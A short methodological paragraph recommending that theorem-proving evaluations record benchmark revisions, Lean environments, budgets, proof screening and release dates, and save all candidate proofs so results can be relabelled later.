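Authors can make later comparisons easier by recording their experimental conditions. *h1* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, has appendix sections on benchmark revisions and Lean environments, budgets, proof screening, and model and benchmark release dates. Saving every candidate along with this information would let others relabel the results when someone finds another flaw or faulty statement.
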